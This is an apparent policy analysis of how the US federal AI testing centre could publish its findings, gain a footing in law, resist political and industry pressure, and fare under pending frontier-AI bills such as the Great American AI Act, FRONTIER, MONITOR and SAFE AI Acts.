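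Delaying publication would deal with many of the risks, since the developer could fix a flaw before it became public. But models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a 90-day delay would have held back the findings on Fable 5 until after its replacement came out. It would be better to publish a short summary on the day of the model's release and a fuller report a few months later.

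The summary could give the dangers tested, what access the testers had and for how long, the main scores with margins of error, and whether the developer had fixed the problems. For the invented biology model, the centre could report that 34% of students completed the procedure with the model and 20% without it, and that it had confirmed the developer's stronger safeguards. The centre would leave out the prompts, the answers and the name of the procedure. A hospital or bank could use the summary when choosing a model, and a scientist could spot an unsuitable control group.

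The remaining detail could go into a classified annex for agencies that need it. Officials may use the annex for findings that are merely embarrassing, so someone outside the centre with a security clearance should compare the annex with the public summary. Officials who want to withhold the summary as well should have to record a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. The June pause had no reported end date beyond the time needed to carry out the order.

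The framework needs less protection than the test results, because knowing the review procedure would help an attacker very little. The White House could publish how a company applies, what access it must give, how long a review takes and how to contest the outcome, while keeping the test tasks classified.

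## What legal footing would keep the programme stable and independent?

Congress could make the federal centre much harder to sideline by writing its duties into law and giving it a right to publish. Those changes alone would not protect its director from dismissal or guarantee it access to companies' models. Several bills would go further, but by early December 2026 none had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

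### A centre without a law of its own

A Commerce Secretary set the centre's duties by announcement, and a later Secretary could rewrite them the same way. The administration's AI Action Plan adds further tasks, but IFP points out that it only lists what agencies "should" do and is not binding. Companies submit their models voluntarily. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to the centre's staff.

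Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability from political theory, under which an overseer must be able to see what someone does, make them justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The centre can see part of what a company does if the company agrees, but it cannot demand a justification or impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA as strong on accountability for medical devices because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can withdraw authorisation afterwards. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the law does give the FDA powers that the centre lacks.

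This weak footing has damaged the testing less than one might expect. The centre outlasted the executive order that created it, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. The damage is easier to see in who runs the centre, what it publishes and whether anyone uses its results.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director in April 2026, after four days in the job, reportedly in part because of its hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule could have dealt with Burns's background by keeping the director out of tests of Anthropic's models. That would have been awkward, since those models are among the most important the centre tests, but a deputy could have signed off the results.

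Chris Fall succeeded Burns, and NIST's director then took over from Fall, so the centre had three heads between April and July, while officials were arguing over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Each new head had little time to earn trust, though a more established one might not have won those arguments either.

No statute names the centre, so officials have been able to rename it twice. The first time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also changed its priorities. By contrast, Congress named the Department of Defense in law, so the president could add "Department of War" only as what the Congressional Research Service calls a secondary designation.

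### Limiting political pressure

The obvious safeguard is a statute that establishes the centre and lists its duties, so that a Secretary could not abolish it or drop biosecurity from its work by issuing a press release. Transformer adds that a more secure centre might find it easier to recruit. But a statute would also make the centre's work harder to change. A law written in 2026, after a summer of AI-enabled break-ins, would probably focus too much on hacking and too little on whatever causes alarm in 2030. To leave room for new threats, Congress could list a few subjects the centre must always cover and let it add others.

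But a statute of this kind would not have protected Burns. The draft Great American AI Act borrows text from an earlier bill under which the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Secretary would normally be able to dismiss the director too.

A fixed term would help only a little. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, and President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Congress could go further and allow dismissal only for serious failings, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator. Courts have been readier to accept protection for lower-ranking officials with narrow duties, though it is uncertain how far that still holds. A director who only tests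 models and publishes results would probably have a better chance of keeping this protection than one who can also block a release. (Strong protection has its own cost, which is that an administration could be stuck with a bad director for years.)

It may be more practical to protect the work than the person in charge. The June pause on the centre's reports was possible because no law required the centre to publish anything. Congress could require it to publish a summary of each test of a released model. The centre could also announce release dates for its regular comparisons well in advance, as federal statistical agencies do, which would make it difficult to delay them quietly. It could also describe its methods in each report without revealing the private test tasks. This would take staff time, and developers would learn something about how to prepare for the tests.

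Reports to Congress are useful only if they arrive unedited. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service, sends annual reports straight to Congress without the Treasury reviewing them first. A similar rule would let the centre tell Congress, in a classified version where necessary, that officials had ignored a result or that a company had refused access. The centre might lose goodwill as a result, since senior officials may stop inviting its staff to meetings if they expect those meetings to appear in a report.

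Officials could also put pressure on the centre through its budget. Its 2026 funding is worded as "up to" a set amount, which is a maximum with no minimum. Changing the wording to "not less than" would stop NIST or the Commerce Department from quietly underfunding the centre. Congress could also approve some of the money a year ahead, as it does for most veterans' health care, so that long studies could continue if it missed a budget deadline. But lawmakers would then lose some of their ability to cut off a centre that was doing poor work.

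Outside scientists could judge the quality of the work. NIST already has a visiting committee of outside experts that reviews its programmes, and Rost notes that the FDA's advisory committees hold their proceedings in public. A similar panel could examine a sample of the centre's tests each year, checking whether the centre chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and whether its conclusions follow from the scores. Members would be hard to find, because many qualified people work for developers or take money from them. The panel could include statisticians and security researchers from other fields, who would need more time to learn the subject but would have less at stake.

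### Depending on companies for access

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

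Testers who need a company's goodwill may soften a finding, or never ask for the fine-tuning access they want, to protect their access to the next model. This is harder to notice than a company's refusal. There is no public evidence that the centre has done this, but a centre with only a handful of agreements could lose access to a large share of the models it studies by offending one company.

If the centre published the same minimum terms for every developer, no company could privately negotiate gentler treatment. The centre could also list which companies had signed. Both steps would cost almost nothing, but a company that dislikes the terms may leave. Only a legal power to demand access would prevent this, and it would bring lawsuits over trade secrets and a heavier security burden. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could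 make those systems a target.

A legal power also has little effect without people to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined a blueprint for compulsory testing by the centre before release, and concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed. If the centre could not keep up, it would have to approve models without adequate testing or delay releases for no good reason.

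Companies can also influence the law under which the centre works. In October, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Hashim wants strong regulation and judges the draft by that standard. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and they know things that lawmakers don't. The best defence is for congressional committees to have technical advice from people no developer pays. The centre's own staff could provide it if the law let them brief Congress directly.

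### Staff who come from the companies and go back

Conflict-of-interest law already deals with new recruits who own shares in a developer, but it does less to restrict people who leave. Federal law permanently bars former employees from representing a company to the government on specific matters they handled. They can still work for the company and advise it behind the scenes, so a tester could join a developer the month after evaluating its model.

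A tester who leaves to work for a developer might have tested its model leniently in the hope of a job, which would be very hard to prove. The tester would also remember the private test tasks. The centre can reduce the first risk by having two people sign each report, at least one of whom has never worked for the developer and is not looking for work there. It can reduce the second by replacing the tasks that a departing employee knew well. Both measures take staff time, and a small team may struggle to find a second signatory.

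Congress could also require a waiting period before senior testers join a company whose models they have tested. If the wait were unpaid, it would drive away recruits, who already accept a large pay cut to work for the government. Paying ten departing testers a year for six months each, at the $195,200 salary in IFP's estimate, would cost just under $1 million, which a centre with a budget of $27 million could afford. The wait would also delay testers' return to industry, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Six months is probably long enough for most purposes, since the developer will often have replaced the model by then.

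A complete ban on recruiting from frontier companies would be a mistake, because few people learn to train and attack these models anywhere else.

### The bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The five proposals that matter most for in-house research differ in who would do the testing and whether anyone could act on the results.

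| Bill | Stage by early December 2026 | Who would test | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House Science Committee advanced it in June | The centre, by agreement | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Private auditors licensed by the centre | Penalties and injunctions for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Democratic bill without its original Republican co-leader | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
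| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest proposal. It would put the centre's existing work on a legal footing and authorise $20 million, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the act the centre could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better".

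The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and change the centre's job. The draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before each new frontier model, report accidents to the centre, and hire auditors licensed by the centre. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil penalties and injunctions for companies that do not comply. However, the draft would not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer.

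Under this design, the centre might spend its time supervising auditors instead of doing its own research. It would still need its own testers to judge the auditors' work, so part of the $100 million should go to repeating a sample of the auditors' tests.

The draft stalled over a different issue, its plan to override many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because of that provision. Some Republicans objected too, and Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter".

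Its sponsors then took out the frontier provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the Act's duties as varying with a developer's size. The original bill included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which praised it. The original bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

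Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised version, though talks continue. It describes Trahan's bill as the least prescriptive of the three newest bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes much further by requiring approval for each release of an advanced model. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

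The SAFE AI Act would do the most for in-house research. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release, which would cover the internal models that Executive Order 14409 does not. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act would also provide for civil penalties, emergency powers and "due process".

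Hashim and colleagues give no budget figure for any of the three newest bills, and the omission matters most for this one. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. A team of six at each would take 30 people, about as many as the centre's 2026 budget could support, leaving nobody to write tests or examine Chinese models. The institute still thinks that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry. That seems right, provided that the centre gets the money to carry out its new duty.

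Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors between power plants for this reason. AI evaluators could move to a different company every year or two, though they would need time to learn each company's systems. A central team could also recheck some of their results.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Enforcing the limit on improvement would depend heavily on the centre's measurements. Developers would gain from making a new model look weak, and their lawyers would challenge the centre's choice of benchmarks and margins of error. The centre's present ability scores are good enough for comparing countries,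 but probably not for deciding in court whether a company has broken such a limit.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the act would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. It is less of a problem for the evaluators, because the centre would need much of that time to recruit and train them. Congress could bring forward the duties that need few staff, such as reporting incidents.

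Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the sponsors of all three newer bills. Each bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A bill that only puts the centre into law has the best chance of getting either.

### Would legal powers end cooperation?

At present, companies can show the centre an unfinished model without handing evidence to a regulator. If the centre could fine them or block a release, their lawyers might insist on reviewing every answer first, and engineers might stop volunteering information about problems. The centre could then learn less than it does now, even with a stronger legal right to information.

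UK AISI's experience seems to support this objection, since companies have cooperated with it and its work informs British regulation even though it has no regulatory powers.

But the British institute has never had any powers, so its example cannot show that powers would have ruined the relationship. It also had no legal right to insist on access when the White House asked companies to hold back new models in September. American legislation could stop an American official or company from cutting off the federal centre in the same way, though it would not protect a British institute from such a request.

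American developers already face government restrictions on their models, so they do not have the option of a harmless research partner. The government restricted Fable and GPT-5.6 without a published standard for either decision. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company may well cooperate more readily under a law that sets out what happens after a bad result, and how to appeal, than if it has to guess.

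The objection is still a good reason to keep testers and enforcers apart. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons, but accidents and crimes are not protected.

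The centre could work in a similar way, with another Commerce office handling licences and penalties. Testers would report ordinary flaws to the developer and give it time to fix them. The testers would have to tell the enforcement office about any result above a preset danger threshold and any developer's refusal to provide legally required access. Some developers would still withhold information, and the two offices would sometimes disagree about whether a result was above the threshold.

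The law should make the government liable for accidents in its own tests. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Anthropic could be sued for an accident like UK AISI's in July, it would have a strong reason to stop lending testers versions of its models without cyber filters.
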